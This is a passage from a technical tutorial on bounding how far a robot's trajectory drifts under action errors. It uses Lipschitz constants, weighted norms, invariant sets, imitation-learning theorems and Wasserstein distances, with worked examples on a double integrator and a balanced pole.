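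For a vehicle that replays recorded commands, $L_x = 1.0512$ is the right constant, and the bound after 100 steps is about $287\,\delta$. A constant error produces a true drift of about $51\,\delta$, most of it in position. With feedback, the composed bound is more than a million times larger than $287\,\delta$, although feedback makes the true drift about 50 times smaller.

### Why the norm matters

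The value 1.0001 is specific to the Euclidean norm and the chosen units, and the same vehicle can have a very different constant in others. In the maximum norm, the constant of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For $M$ that is $0.995 + 0.0925 = 1.0875$, and the bound after 100 steps becomes about $5{,}000\,\delta$. If position is in centimetres and velocity stays in metres per second, the Euclidean constant is about 9.3, which makes the bound useless.

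The eigenvalues of $M$ are $0.9225 \pm 0.0632i$, whatever the norm or units. Their modulus, $\sqrt{0.855} \approx 0.925$, is the factor by which a gap shrinks per step in the long run. No norm can bring $L$ below the largest eigenvalue modulus, but for every matrix some norm brings $L$ as close to it as required.

For this vehicle, one such norm is

$$\lVert x\rVert_w = \sqrt{x_1^2 + 1.45\,x_1x_2 + 0.925\,x_2^2}.$$

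For example, the state $(1, 0)$ has weighted length 1. One step takes it to $(0.995, -0.1)$, whose squared weighted length is $0.990 - 0.144 + 0.009 = 0.855$. A step multiplies the squared weighted length of every other state by the same factor, so here $L$ is exactly $\sqrt{0.855}$.

The weighted norm works because of its cross term $1.45\,x_1x_2$. A vehicle that is right of its target and moving further right is in a worse position than one equally far right and moving back at the same speed. The cross term gives the first vehicle a greater distance, whereas the Euclidean distance is the same for both.

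The input gain in this norm is exactly 0.1, so the weighted drift never exceeds $0.1\,\delta/(1 - 0.925) \approx 1.33\,\delta$, however long the run. Distances to obstacles on the track are measured in ordinary length, which is at most 2.06 times the weighted length, so the ordinary drift is at most $2.73\,\delta$. For position alone, the conversion factor is 1.52 and the bound is $2.02\,\delta$.

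| Constant | Value | Drift bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Composed, Euclidean norm | 1.232 | $490{,}000{,}000\,\delta$ |
| Closed loop, maximum norm | 1.0875 | $5{,}000\,\delta$ |
| Closed loop, Euclidean norm | 1.0001 | $10\,\delta$ |
| Closed loop, weighted norm, converted back | 0.925 | $2.7\,\delta$ |

Changing the norm would not bring the composed bound below 1. The matrix $A$ has eigenvalue 1, so $L_x$ is at least 1 in every norm, and the policy's term adds to it.

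For nonlinear systems, the weights may need to change from state to state. In *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) define a system as contracting if some measure of distance shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. With the Euclidean distance, this is ordinary Lipschitz analysis. They note that nonlinear systems generally need other measures, and they train a neural network to supply the weights.

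### The price of a better norm

The conversion factor can be large. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov trained a controller and a state-dependent metric together for a quadrotor with 10 state variables. In their metric, the distance between two undisturbed runs shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per second. They allowed the squared metric length to be anywhere from 1 to 50 times the squared ordinary length, so converting to the metric and back can loosen the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$. Under this bound, the ordinary distance between two runs could grow to about seven times its initial value before shrinking, and it is guaranteed to be below its initial value only after about 20 seconds.

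Some of this allowance may reflect real behaviour. Two runs can separate for a while before they converge, even when every eigenvalue has modulus below 1. This is called transient growth, and it occurs only if the matrix is non-normal, which means that its eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another (or that there are too few of them). For a normal matrix, the Euclidean norm equals the largest modulus, so no gap can grow even once. A simple non-normal example is

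$$N = \begin{bmatrix}0.9 & 1\\ 0 & 0.9\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9. An initial gap of 1 in the second coordinate feeds into the first at every step, so the gap in the first coordinate reaches 3.9 after nine steps and then decays to zero.

Suppose an error adds $d$ to the second coordinate at every step. The first coordinate then settles at $100d$, but the formula gives a limit of only $d/(1 - 0.9) = 10d$ if we use the eigenvalue 0.9 as $L$. The formula requires a norm in which each step shrinks distances, and in the Euclidean norm $L$ for $N$ is about 1.53, not 0.9.

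Counting the second coordinate $s$ times as heavily as the first produces a suitable norm once $s$ is large enough. The error then counts $s$ times as much as well:

| Weight $s$ | $L$ in the weighted norm | Bound on the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.006 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.951 | $206d$ |
| 20 | 0.925 | $268d$ |
| 100 | 0.905 | $1{,}053d$ |

The norm with the smallest $L$ gives the worst of the three finite bounds. So it's better to choose the weights by the final bound on the drift than by $L$ alone.

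The price can also be written as a constant in front of the power. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (2022) uses Gelfand's formula, which relates the norms of a matrix's powers to its eigenvalues, to obtain

$$\lVert F^t\rVert \le C_F\,\rho^t \quad\text{for all } t \ge 0$$

for a closed-loop matrix $F$. The paper sets $\rho$ halfway between 1 and the largest eigenvalue modulus. In this form the drift stays below $C_F B\delta/(1-\rho)$. A large $C_F$ also reduces how much nonlinearity the paper's stability result can tolerate, because the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinear part must be less than $(1-\rho)/(C_F(1+\lVert K\rVert))$, where $K$ is the feedback gain. For the double integrator, the weighted norm gives $C_F = 2.67$ with $\rho = 0.925$, and a drift bound of $3.6\,\delta$. This is a little worse than $2.73\,\delta$ because the error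 is converted into the weighted norm in its worst direction, when in fact it always enters through $B$.

*The Power of Learned Locally Linear Models for Nonlinear Policy Optimization* (2023) uses both the largest norm and the sum of the norms of the closed-loop transition matrices over several steps. The largest norm measures how far a single gap can grow, and is about 3.9 for $N$. In a linear system, the sum can replace the growth factor. For $N$ the sum is about 103, close to the true worst case of 100.5.

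### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of states, while a local one only has to hold for pairs in a given set $X$. The local constant is never larger than the global one, and for real machines the difference can determine whether the drift is bounded.

Suppose, for example, that motor limits restrict the double integrator's policy to commands of at most 1 m/s² in either direction. Two vehicles far to the right of the target both receive the command $-1$, so the feedback no longer reduces the gap between them. The gap evolves under $A$ alone, so the global constant is at least 1 in every norm. Close to the target, the policy stays within its limits, and the local constant is still 0.925 in the weighted norm. When a global constant is too large, Liu and colleagues similarly suggest building some feedback into the dynamics and bounding the resulting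 constant on subsets of the state space.

Using a local constant requires a proof that both runs stay in $X$ for the whole horizon. One way to prove this is to find a forward invariant set, which a run never leaves once inside. For the limited vehicle, we can use the set of states with weighted length at most 0.63, where the intended command never exceeds 1. One step of the closed loop reduces the length to at most $0.925 \times 0.63 \approx 0.583$, and the action error adds at most $0.1\,\delta$. So if both runs start in this set and $\delta$ is at most 0.47, they stay in it and the bound of $2.73\,\delta$ holds for all time.

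Skipping this step can make the bound false. For example, if a steady push adds 1.2 m/s² to the vehicle's acceleration and the motor can cancel only 1 m/s², the vehicle accelerates away without limit. The local formula would still give a maximum drift of about 3.3.

Al Makdah and colleagues use the same kind of argument for a learned policy on a ball of radius $r$. The expert's closed loop brings any state in the ball to within $qr$ of the centre, for some $q$ below 1. The total action error moves the next state by at most $B\delta$, so the run stays in the ball if $B\delta \le (1-q)r$. Their drift bound is then the smallest of three quantities: the growth-factor bound with the closed loop's own constant, a bound based on the expert's stability, and $2r$, the largest distance between two points in the ball.

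Li and colleagues prove invariance before they check contraction. They train an energy-like function $V$ that falls by at least a fraction $\kappa$ at every step inside a box. The states in the box with $V$ below some level $c$ then form an invariant set, as long as the next state also remains in the box. This proof assumes there are no action errors. If $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, an error can raise it by at most $L_V B\delta$, so $V$ still stays below $c$ if $L_V B\delta \le \kappa c$ and the errors don't push the state out of the box.

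When no invariant set is available, the drift bound can sometimes establish, one step at a time, that the disturbed run stays in $X$. Suppose the ideal run stays at least a distance $r$ inside $X$. As long as the bound for the current step is at most $r$, the disturbed run is also in $X$, so the local constant is valid for the next step. The argument isn't circular, because each step relies only on earlier steps. Once the bound exceeds $r$, it no longer guarantees that the disturbed run is in $X$.

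If the local constant comes from the largest slope of the closed loop in $X$, the straight line between the two states must also lie in $X$, because the slope could be larger outside it. This always holds when $X$ is convex, such as a ball or a box. With a state-dependent metric, the shortest path may be curved, so the tracking guarantee for the quadrotor requires a whole tube around the planned trajectory to fit inside the certified region. If the tube is measured in ordinary distance, the quadrotor's initial distance from the plan must be within about 14% of the tube's radius.

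In continuous time, the state could also leave $X$ and return between two control steps. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) rules this out by guessing a set $S$ and computing every velocity that can occur in it. If moving the current states at any of those velocities, for any time up to the step length, keeps them in $S$, then no trajectory leaves $S$ during the step. For example, if $dx/dt = x^2$ starts from $x = 1$, with a step of 0.1 and the guess $S = [1, 1.3]$, the velocity in $S$ is at most 1.69, so the state reaches at most 1.169 and the guess is confirmed. With a step of 0.3, no interval passes the test, even though the true state only reaches 1.43, so a shorter step is needed.

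Harapanahalli and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that the quadrotor's certified region is invariant and to enforce limits on its commands. Of the 100 runs they simulated from random starting points in the region, some left it, then returned and converged to the planned trajectory. The certified rate does not apply to a run while it is outside the region.

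## Where the action error is measured

The drift bound combines an action error with a Lipschitz constant, and the correct constant depends on whether the error is measured on an expert's recordings or on the robot's own runs. Using the wrong constant can make the bound far too small.

### Two ways to split the gap

Suppose the erring controller is itself a policy $\hat\pi$, such as a learned or quantised network, so the disturbed run follows $x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\hat\pi(x_t))$. The original derivation compared the two runs through the point $f(x_t,\pi(x_t))$, which the disturbed run would have reached with one intended action. This gives

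$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + B\,\lVert\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi(x_t)\rVert.$$

Here we measure the action error at the disturbed run's state, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop under the intended policy. We call this the disturbed-run form.

The derivation also works with $f(x^*_t,\hat\pi(x^*_t))$, the point that the ideal run would have reached with one erring action:

$$x_{t+1}-x^*_{t+1} = \big[f(x_t,\hat\pi(x_t)) - f(x^*_t,\hat\pi(x^*_t))\big] + \big[f(x^*_t,\hat\pi(x^*_t)) - f(x^*_t,\pi(x^*_t))\big].$$

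The first bracket applies the erring policy's closed loop to two states $e_t$ apart. If $\hat L$ is the Lipschitz constant of that loop, then

$$e_{t+1} \le \hat L\,e_t + B\,\lVert\hat\pi(x^*_t)-\pi(x^*_t)\rVert.$$

This bound, the ideal-run form, is the original bound with the two policies swapped. The swap is valid because the distance between two runs does not depend on which one we call ideal. The growth factor has the same formula in both forms, with $L$ in one and $\hat L$ in the other.

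Suppose the pole starts upright, with the intended policy $\pi(x) = -0.6x$ and a learned policy $\hat\pi(x) = -0.2x + 0.01$. The ideal run stays at zero, where the learned action is off by 0.01. The learned policy's closed loop is $1.1x + 0.005$, so the ideal-run form gives $0.005 \times (1.1^{50}-1)/0.1 \approx 5.8$ degrees after 50 steps, which is exactly the true drift.

On the disturbed run, the action error grows with the tilt and reaches 2.1 by the last action. With this error and $L = 0.9$, the disturbed-run form gives a bound of 10.6 degrees, which is loose but valid. Combining the ideal run's error of 0.01 with the intended policy's constant of 0.9 instead gives 0.05 degrees, less than a hundredth of the true drift. This mistake is easy to make because a small error on the expert's data and a stable expert both seem reassuring.

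If the action error does not depend on the state, the two forms coincide. Adding 0.1 to every command, as in the earlier pole examples, leaves the closed loop's constant unchanged, and the error is the same in every state.

### What each form requires

| | Disturbed-run form | Ideal-run form |
|---|---|---|
| States where the error counts | Those the erring policy reaches | Those the intended policy reaches |
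| Closed loop that sets the constant | Intended policy's | Erring policy's |
| Data for estimating the error | Intended actions along the erring policy's runs | Demonstrations by the intended policy |
| Certificate for bounding the error | One that covers every state the erring policy could reach | One for each state of the ideal run |

When the intended policy is a program, an engineer can run it alongside the erring one and compare their actions, as *ActQuant* did with a quantised robot policy and its 16-bit original. If the policy is instead a human expert's, the expert would have to label the states that the learner reaches. Al Makdah and colleagues note that such methods require the expert to be available throughout.

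Even then, the comparison covers only past runs. Bounding future runs requires the error to be small throughout a region. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) computes the largest error exactly for networks that copy model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead and applies the first planned action. For the linear systems in that paper, both the controller and a network with ReLU units are made of linear pieces, so a mixed-integer optimisation can find the largest difference between their actions. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) also computes how steeply this difference can change over the region.

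For the ideal-run form, recordings of the expert are enough to measure the error, but they do not bound $\hat L$. For example, the policies $-0.6x + 0.01$ and $-0.2x + 0.01$ have the same error on the upright run, but after 50 steps the first has drifted by 0.05 degrees and the second by 5.8 degrees.

The bound that Janvier and Meunier prove for learned dynamics is an ideal-run bound in continuous time. They evaluate the learned model at the true state, so the errors are the ones on the recorded trajectory and the exponent contains the learned model's Lipschitz constant. An earlier line of their proof keeps the error at each moment separate. Its discrete counterpart for policies is

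$$e_H \le B\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\hat L^{\,H-1-k}\,\lVert\hat\pi(x^*_k)-\pi(x^*_k)\rVert.$$

If the error on a recording is large only near the end, this sum can be much smaller than a bound that uses the largest error at every step.

Sensor errors can rule out the ideal-run form. If an adversary can choose a different sensor error at every state, two almost identical states can produce actions that differ by nearly $2\delta$. The erring controller then has no finite Lipschitz constant, which the ideal-run form needs. The disturbed-run form still applies because it uses only the intended policy's closed loop.

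### The theorem of Cheng and colleagues

Cheng and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the drift of a learned policy using its error on the expert's path. In continuous time, with $\pi$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the learner, two runs from the same start satisfy

$$\lVert x(t)-x^*(t)\rVert \le \frac{L_a}{\beta}\big(e^{\beta t}-1\big)\max_{0\le\tau\le t}\lVert\hat\pi(x^*(\tau))-\pi(x^*(\tau))\rVert,$$

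$$\beta = L_s + L_aL_\pi + L_aL_e.$$

$L_s$ and $L_a$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics in the state and the action, and $L_\pi$ is the Lipschitz constant of the expert policy $\pi$. $L_e$ bounds the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) of the policy error $\hat\pi(x)-\pi(x)$. The theorem assumes that both runs stay in a bounded convex set on which the policies are continuously differentiable.

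The proof starts from the disturbed-run form, with the error at the learner's state. The recordings contain only the expert's states, so the error has to be moved from one run to the other. Along the straight line between them, the policy error can change by at most $L_e$ times the distance:

$$\lVert\hat\pi(x)-\pi(x)\rVert \le \lVert\hat\pi(x^*)-\pi(x^*)\rVert + L_e\lVert x-x^*\rVert.$$

The last term is proportional to the drift, so it joins the growth rate, where it contributes $L_aL_e$. Grönwall's inequality then gives the theorem.

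The other two terms of $\beta$ are the composed bound for the expert's closed loop. This bound ignores the direction of the feedback, so $\beta$ can never be negative, even if the expert is very stable. Take $dx/dt = x + u$, with the expert $u = -2x$ and the learner $u = -1.9x + 0.01$. The constants are $L_s = L_a = 1$, $L_\pi = 2$ and $L_e = 0.1$, so $\beta = 3.1$. If both runs start at zero, the theorem's bound on the drift after five seconds is more than 17,000, while the true drift is 0.011.

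Keeping the expert's closed loop whole removes this looseness. Its solutions approach each other at a rate of 1, so the growth rate becomes $-1 + 0.1 = -0.9$ and the bound equals the true drift. In discrete time, with $\delta^*$ for the largest error on the ideal run, the same argument gives

$$e_{t+1} \le (L + BL_e)\,e_t + B\delta^*.$$

The drift then stays below $B\delta^*/(1-L-BL_e)$ if $L + BL_e$ is less than 1. For the pole with $\hat\pi(x) = -0.2x + 0.01$, $L_e$ is 0.4 and $L + BL_e = 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1$, which equals the learned loop's constant $\hat L$. $L + BL_e$ is never below $\hat L$, so the ideal-run form is at least as tight when $\hat L$ is available. The version with $L_e$ is useful when the expert's stability is known and the learner closely resembles the expert.

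Cheng and colleagues use the theorem to motivate a change to imitation learning. Their learner matches the expert's actions and also how quickly those actions change along the recorded path. They prove that the action error at time $t$ is at most its initial value plus $t$ times the largest mismatch in these rates, which tightens the last factor in the drift bound.

However, this training does not control $L_e$ in every direction. The extra loss depends on the policy's Jacobian only along the expert's direction of motion, whereas $L_e$ covers the states between the two runs, which may lie to one side of the path. If an expert drives down the middle of a straight road, the recording shows how the steering changes along the road but not how it should change when the car is too far left. Recordings that approach the same states from several directions would help.

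In their experiments, matching the rates improved control. They trained on 10,000 recorded steps of an expert two-legged walker in simulation and scored the learner on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Ordinary imitation scored 26.7, and adding the rate term raised this to 91.1. A separate comparison started from a reinforcement learning method that uses recorded data and tested whether a smoother network would do as well. Constraining the network's Lipschitz constant gave an average score of 14.7 over nine tasks, while their full method, which also changes how the learner estimates future reward, reached 45.8. This fits the theorem, since a low Lipschitz constant does not make the learner's feedback resemble the expert's. But the scores measure reward, not drift, so they test the bound only indirectly.

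*TaSIL* (2022), short for Taylor series imitation learning, also matches derivatives of the expert's policy, up to any chosen order. It assumes that the expert's closed loop tolerates input perturbations up to some size $\eta$. This assumption, restated in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), is a form of input-to-state stability, meaning that the effect of different starting states fades and the remaining gap depends only on the size of the perturbations. A closed loop with $L$ below 1 satisfies this, with a remaining gap of at most $B\delta/(1-L)$. *TaSIL* then derives limits on the error and its derivatives along the expert's path that keep the runs within a chosen distance of each other. Cheng and colleagues consider the method promising but too complex to evaluate in practice. Their own loss takes less computation because it avoids the full Jacobian, but it leaves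 the sideways slopes unconstrained.

### Certificates that cover only tested states

If a certificate bounds the action error by $\delta$ at every state, the disturbed-run form applies. Wherever the disturbed run goes, its next action is within $\delta$ of the intended one, so the recursion holds at every step, even if the error depends on the state or an adversary chooses it.

Certificates issued only at tested states do not support this argument, because one slightly wrong action can take the disturbed run to a state that nobody tested. Testing more states doesn't solve this by itself, since the disturbed run can still pass between them.

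The repair is to certify a region around the ideal run. Let $\delta_r$ be a bound on the action error at every state within a distance $r$ of the ideal state at the same step, and define the computed drift

$$D_t = B\delta_r\,\frac{L^t-1}{L-1}.$$

The step-by-step argument that justified a local Lipschitz constant also works here. The drift and $D_0$ both start at zero, and whenever $e_t \le D_t \le r$, the disturbed state is inside the certified region. Its action error is then at most $\delta_r$, and

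$$e_{t+1} \le L D_t + B\delta_r = D_{t+1}.$$

So the bound holds up to and including the first step at which the computed drift exceeds $r$. An engineer can find this step before the robot moves by putting $\delta_r$ into the horizon formula.

A larger radius usually means a larger $\delta_r$. For the upright pole with the learned policy $-0.5x + 0.01$, the error at a tilt of $x$ is $0.1x + 0.01$, so $\delta_r = 0.01 + 0.1r$:

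| Radius $r$ | $\delta_r$ | Steps with $D_t \le r$ | Limit of the computed drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 10 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | no limit | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | no limit | 0.3 |

With a radius of 0.05, the guarantee ends after 10 steps although the pole never falls. A radius of 0.1 covers the whole run, and the true drift also tends to 0.1. A larger radius only weakens the bound.

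For the worse policy $-0.2x + 0.01$, no radius $r$ keeps $D_t$ within $r$ for more than six steps, because $D_t$ uses the largest error in the region from the first step, when the run is still close to the ideal one. In the recursion with $L + BL_e$, the error grows with the drift instead. This recursion gives the exact value of 5.8 degrees at step 50, if the certified region extends that far.

*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a similar idea when the ideal run rests at a target. It lets the network's error grow in proportion to the distance from the target, instead of imposing the same limit everywhere. This is a sensible use of the network's limited capacity, since accuracy matters most near the target, where the controller has to settle.

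### From tested states to a region

A finite number of tests can certify a whole region only if there is a limit on how quickly the error can change between them. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses such a limit for a learned model $g$ of the dynamics $f$. If the difference $f - g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_{f-g}$, the error at a new point is at most the error at the nearest training point plus $L_{f-g}$ times the distance to it. In a one-dimensional example with $L_{f-g} = 0.1919$, this limits the error to 0.1859 everywhere between $-1$ and 2. The planner then keeps the system inside the region where the bound holds, which the paper calls the trusted domain.

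*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) lets the error bound vary from place to place, so the planner can favour routes near the training data. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) computes a tracking error along each candidate route and forms a tube of that width around it. The planner accepts the route only if the whole tube avoids obstacles and stays in the trusted domain. This test plays the same role as checking $D_t \le r$. Both papers estimate some of the constants from samples, so their guarantees hold only with high probability.

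### A guarantee for policies learned from demonstrations

Al Makdah and colleagues certify a ball around the target instead of a tube around one run. A single guarantee therefore covers every starting state in the ball. The total action error is again at most $\alpha\zeta + \varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ limits the learned policy's Lipschitz constant, $\zeta$ the sensor error and $\varepsilon$ the gap from the expert. The disturbed run cannot leave the ball if

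$$\alpha\zeta + \varepsilon \le \frac{(1-q)\,r}{B}, \qquad q = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\kappa-\mu/2}{\gamma\,\underline\kappa}}.$$

The number $q$ comes from the expert's optimality. The expert minimises a discounted cost with discount factor $\gamma$. Each step costs at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$, and the total cost from $x$ lies between $\underline\kappa\lVert x\rVert^2$ and $\bar\kappa\lVert x\rVert^2$. Subtracting the current step's cost from the total leaves at most $(\bar\kappa-\mu/2)\lVert x\rVert^2$. This remainder equals $\gamma$ times the total cost from the next state, and that total cost is at least $\underline\kappa$ times the next state's squared norm. The expert's next state is therefore at most $q\lVert x\rVert$ from the target.

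If the invariance condition holds with $q$ below 1, the drift at every step $t$ is at most the smallest of

$$B(\alpha\zeta+\varepsilon)\frac{L^t-1}{L-1},\qquad 2q^t\lVert x_0\rVert + B(\alpha\zeta+\varepsilon)\frac{1-q^t}{1-q},\qquad 2r.$$

The first expression is the disturbed-run form, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the expert's closed loop. The second expression levels off even if $L$ is 1 or more, because the expert pulls both runs towards the target.

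The condition is demanding, and the vehicle in the paper's experiments does not meet it. The demonstrations start in a ball of radius 2 in Euclidean distance. A vehicle with a position error of 1.99 and a velocity error of 0.199 is just inside this ball. Its commands affect only the velocity, so after 0.1 seconds its position error is 2.0099 whatever the controller does. No expert can keep this vehicle in the ball, and $q$ cannot be below 1.

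A weighted norm avoids this problem. As we saw for the double integrator, the set of states with weighted length at most 0.63 is invariant if the total action error is at most 0.47 m/s². A learned policy with $\alpha = 1.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could then tolerate sensor errors of up to about 0.19. The limit $\alpha$ must also hold slightly outside the set, because a sensor reading can fall there while the vehicle is still inside.

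The remaining difficulty is bounding $\varepsilon$ from a finite set of demonstrations. Suppose every state in the ball lies within $d$ of a recorded one. Between the two states, the learned action changes by at most $\alpha d$ and the expert's by at most $\alpha^* d$, where $\alpha^*$ is the expert's Lipschitz constant, so the error is at most $(\alpha+\alpha^*)d$ plus the largest error on the recordings. Al Makdah and colleagues bound the probability that demonstrations with random starting states leave a larger error. Their bound tightens as the number of demonstrations grows, but it is looser when the demonstrations are longer.

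The number of recordings needed can be very large. For their vehicle, $\alpha^*$ is 0.51. If the learner has the same constant and matches the recordings perfectly, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires a recorded state within 0.049 of every point in the ball. The state has four dimensions, so by volume this takes at least 2.8 million recorded states. Longer runs add little coverage, because a stabilising expert soon brings the vehicle near the centre, and most of the ball's volume is farther out.

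A limit on the slope of the policy error would reduce this number greatly. If $L_e$ were at most 0.05, a recorded state within a distance of 1 would be enough, and the same volume argument would require only 16 recorded states. But the recordings alone cannot establish such a limit, because they do not show how the expert behaves between the recorded states.

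## Random dynamics and other measures of divergence

So far, the state and the action have determined the next state exactly. Outdoors, a gust of wind may also push the pole, so the dynamics need a third input, a random disturbance $w_t$ that is independent from step to step:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t,w_t).$$

Two runs of such a system separate even without action errors. Suppose each gust tilts the pole by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. If both runs follow $\pi(x)=-0.6x$ exactly but have separate gusts, the root-mean-square gap between them settles at 0.32 degrees.

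### The same noise in both runs

We can isolate the action errors by giving the ideal run and the disturbed run the same $w_t$ at every step. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, call this a shared-noise coupling. A coupling is any way of generating two random runs jointly that leaves the probabilities of each run unchanged. In a simulator, sharing the noise means reusing the random seed. Each gust adds the same amount to both tilts, so it cancels when we subtract them, and the pole's drift obeys the same recursion as before.

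The noise does not always cancel. Suppose a shifting load multiplies the uncontrolled tilt by either 0.8 or 1.5 at each step, with equal probability. With the same policy, the closed loop multiplies the tilt by 0.5 or 1.2. A Lipschitz constant that covers every disturbance must be at least 1.2, so the bound grows exponentially, even though the average factor is only 0.85.

Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, define a constant that uses this average. If $\Phi_t(x)$ is the random state after $t$ steps from $x$, the system is Lipschitz continuous in expectation with constant $L$ when

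$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi_t(x)-\Phi_t(y)\rVert \le L^t\,\lVert x-y\rVert \quad\text{for all } x, y \text{ and } t,$$

where both runs share their noise. With independent disturbances, it is enough to check one step.

The drift recursion then holds on average. The intermediate point in the derivation is now $f(x_t,\pi(x_t),w_t)$. Given everything up to step $t$, the gap due to the action error is at most $B\delta$, and the gap due to the different states averages at most $Le_t$. Averaging over the earlier steps as well gives

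$$\mathbb{E}\,e_{t+1}\le L\,\mathbb{E}\,e_t + B\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,e_H \le B\delta\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

For the pole with the shifting load and an action error of 0.1, the expected drift stays below $0.05/0.15$, or a third of a degree. If $B$ is also only an average over the disturbances, the action error must not depend on the current $w_t$.

A bound on the average still allows large drift in individual runs. With probability 1 in 1,024, ten consecutive steps all have the factor 1.2 and together multiply an existing gap by 6.2. Markov's inequality limits the probability that the drift exceeds $r$ to $\mathbb{E}\,e_t/r$, so the chance of a drift above 2 degrees at any given step is at most one in six. The chance that the drift exceeds 2 degrees at some point during a long run can be much higher.

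### Wasserstein distance and model error

A learned model of a random system predicts a probability distribution over the next state, and its random samples need not match the real disturbances, such as gusts of wind. We therefore need a distance between the predicted and true distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest expected distance between a state drawn from one and a state drawn from the other, over all couplings (joint distributions) of the two.

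Here is a two-point version of an example from *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018). From state 0, the real system moves to 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, while the model predicts 1.1 or $-1.1$, also with equal probability. Pairing 1 with 1.1 and $-1$ with $-1.1$ gives an expected distance of 0.1, and the opposite pairing gives 2.1. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller of these, 0.1.

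Two other common measures have the same value for this model as for a much worse one. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It equals 1 here and would still equal 1 if the model predicted 100 or $-100$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, is infinite in both cases.

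The Wasserstein distance is never more than the expected drift, since shared noise is one possible coupling. It can be much less. For example, if one run ends at $w$ and the other at $-w$, where $w$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, the two distributions are identical, so their Wasserstein distance is 0, but the runs always end 2 apart.

A small Wasserstein distance guarantees similar average costs if the cost is Lipschitz in the state, but crash probabilities can still differ greatly. For example, suppose the pole hits a wall at a tilt of 1 degree. If every run under one controller ends at 0.99 degrees and every run under another ends at 1.01 degrees, the crash probabilities are 0 and 1, although the Wasserstein distance is only 0.02 degrees.

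Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to bound a model's error over several steps. Suppose the model's prediction is within $\Delta$ of the true distribution after one step, for every state and action. For a fixed list of $n$ actions, the distance after $n$ steps is at most

$$\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}), \qquad K=\min(K_F,K_T),$$

where $K_F$ and $K_T$ are the Lipschitz constants of the model and the real system. The minimum comes from the two choices of intermediate point that gave the ideal-run and disturbed-run forms. Both are available because $\Delta$ covers every state. The bound is tight for a real system $s\mapsto Ks$ and a model $s\mapsto Ks+\Delta$, which is the construction we used for the drift bound.

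They represent a random model as a random choice among deterministic maps, and $K_F$ is the largest Lipschitz constant of those maps. In their grid example, a robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Two robots in neighbouring cells can end up two cells apart if an obstacle stops one, so $K_F=2$ and the sum after ten steps is $1{,}023\,\Delta$. Averaging over the slips lowers the constant to 1.8 and the sum to about $445\,\Delta$.

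The model error $\Delta$ takes the place of $B\delta$, but the two errors act differently. An action error reaches the state only through the actuators, so on the double integrator an error of $\delta$ moves the position by at most $0.005\,\delta$ in one step. A model error can change the predicted position directly, but it affects the machine only when someone uses the prediction to choose an action. Because the theorem fixes the actions in advance, $K_T$ corresponds to $L_x$, the constant without feedback.

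In experiments on balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, Asadi and colleagues limited the weights of a learned model and trained a policy inside it. An intermediate limit produced the best policy on the real task. A small Lipschitz constant tightens the bound only if the model can still fit the dynamics. Al Makdah and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they capped their policy's Lipschitz constant.

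Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, use the same sum to explain why predictions get worse when a model repeatedly takes its own output as input. Their model avoids this recursion by predicting a whole sequence of future states in one call, but it can still make large errors on the later states, and the one-step error no longer bounds them. They tested the method on 19 simulated humanoid tasks.

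### Counting mismatches

When a controller chooses from a finite list of actions, we can measure error by whether two actions differ rather than by how far apart they are. Let $p$ be the largest probability, over all steps, that the erring controller's action differs from the intended one. If the two runs share the same noise, they are identical until the first mismatch. The chance of any mismatch in $H$ steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is at most $Hp$.

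The drift bound gives the same result if the distance between two states is 0 when they are equal and 1 otherwise. Harder and Peitz note that every system then has $L=1$ in expectation, because equal states with equal noise stay equal and no distance exceeds 1. With this distance, the expected drift is the probability that the states differ. In the bound, $p$ replaces $B\delta$ and the growth factor is $H$.

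Now suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. By the $t$-th step, the chance of a mismatch is at most $tp$, and in the worst case a mismatch costs 1 at that step and every later one. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

$$p\,(1+2+\dots+H)=\frac{pH(H+1)}{2},$$

which is of order $H^2p$. With $p=0.001$ and 100 steps, the chance of any mismatch is at most 10%, and the expected extra cost is at most 5.05 out of a possible 100.

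This bound involves neither $L$ nor $B$, so it is the same for stable and unstable machines. It also requires $p$ only at the states of the ideal run, which an expert's recordings can supply. However, it counts a harmless mismatch as heavily as a disastrous one.

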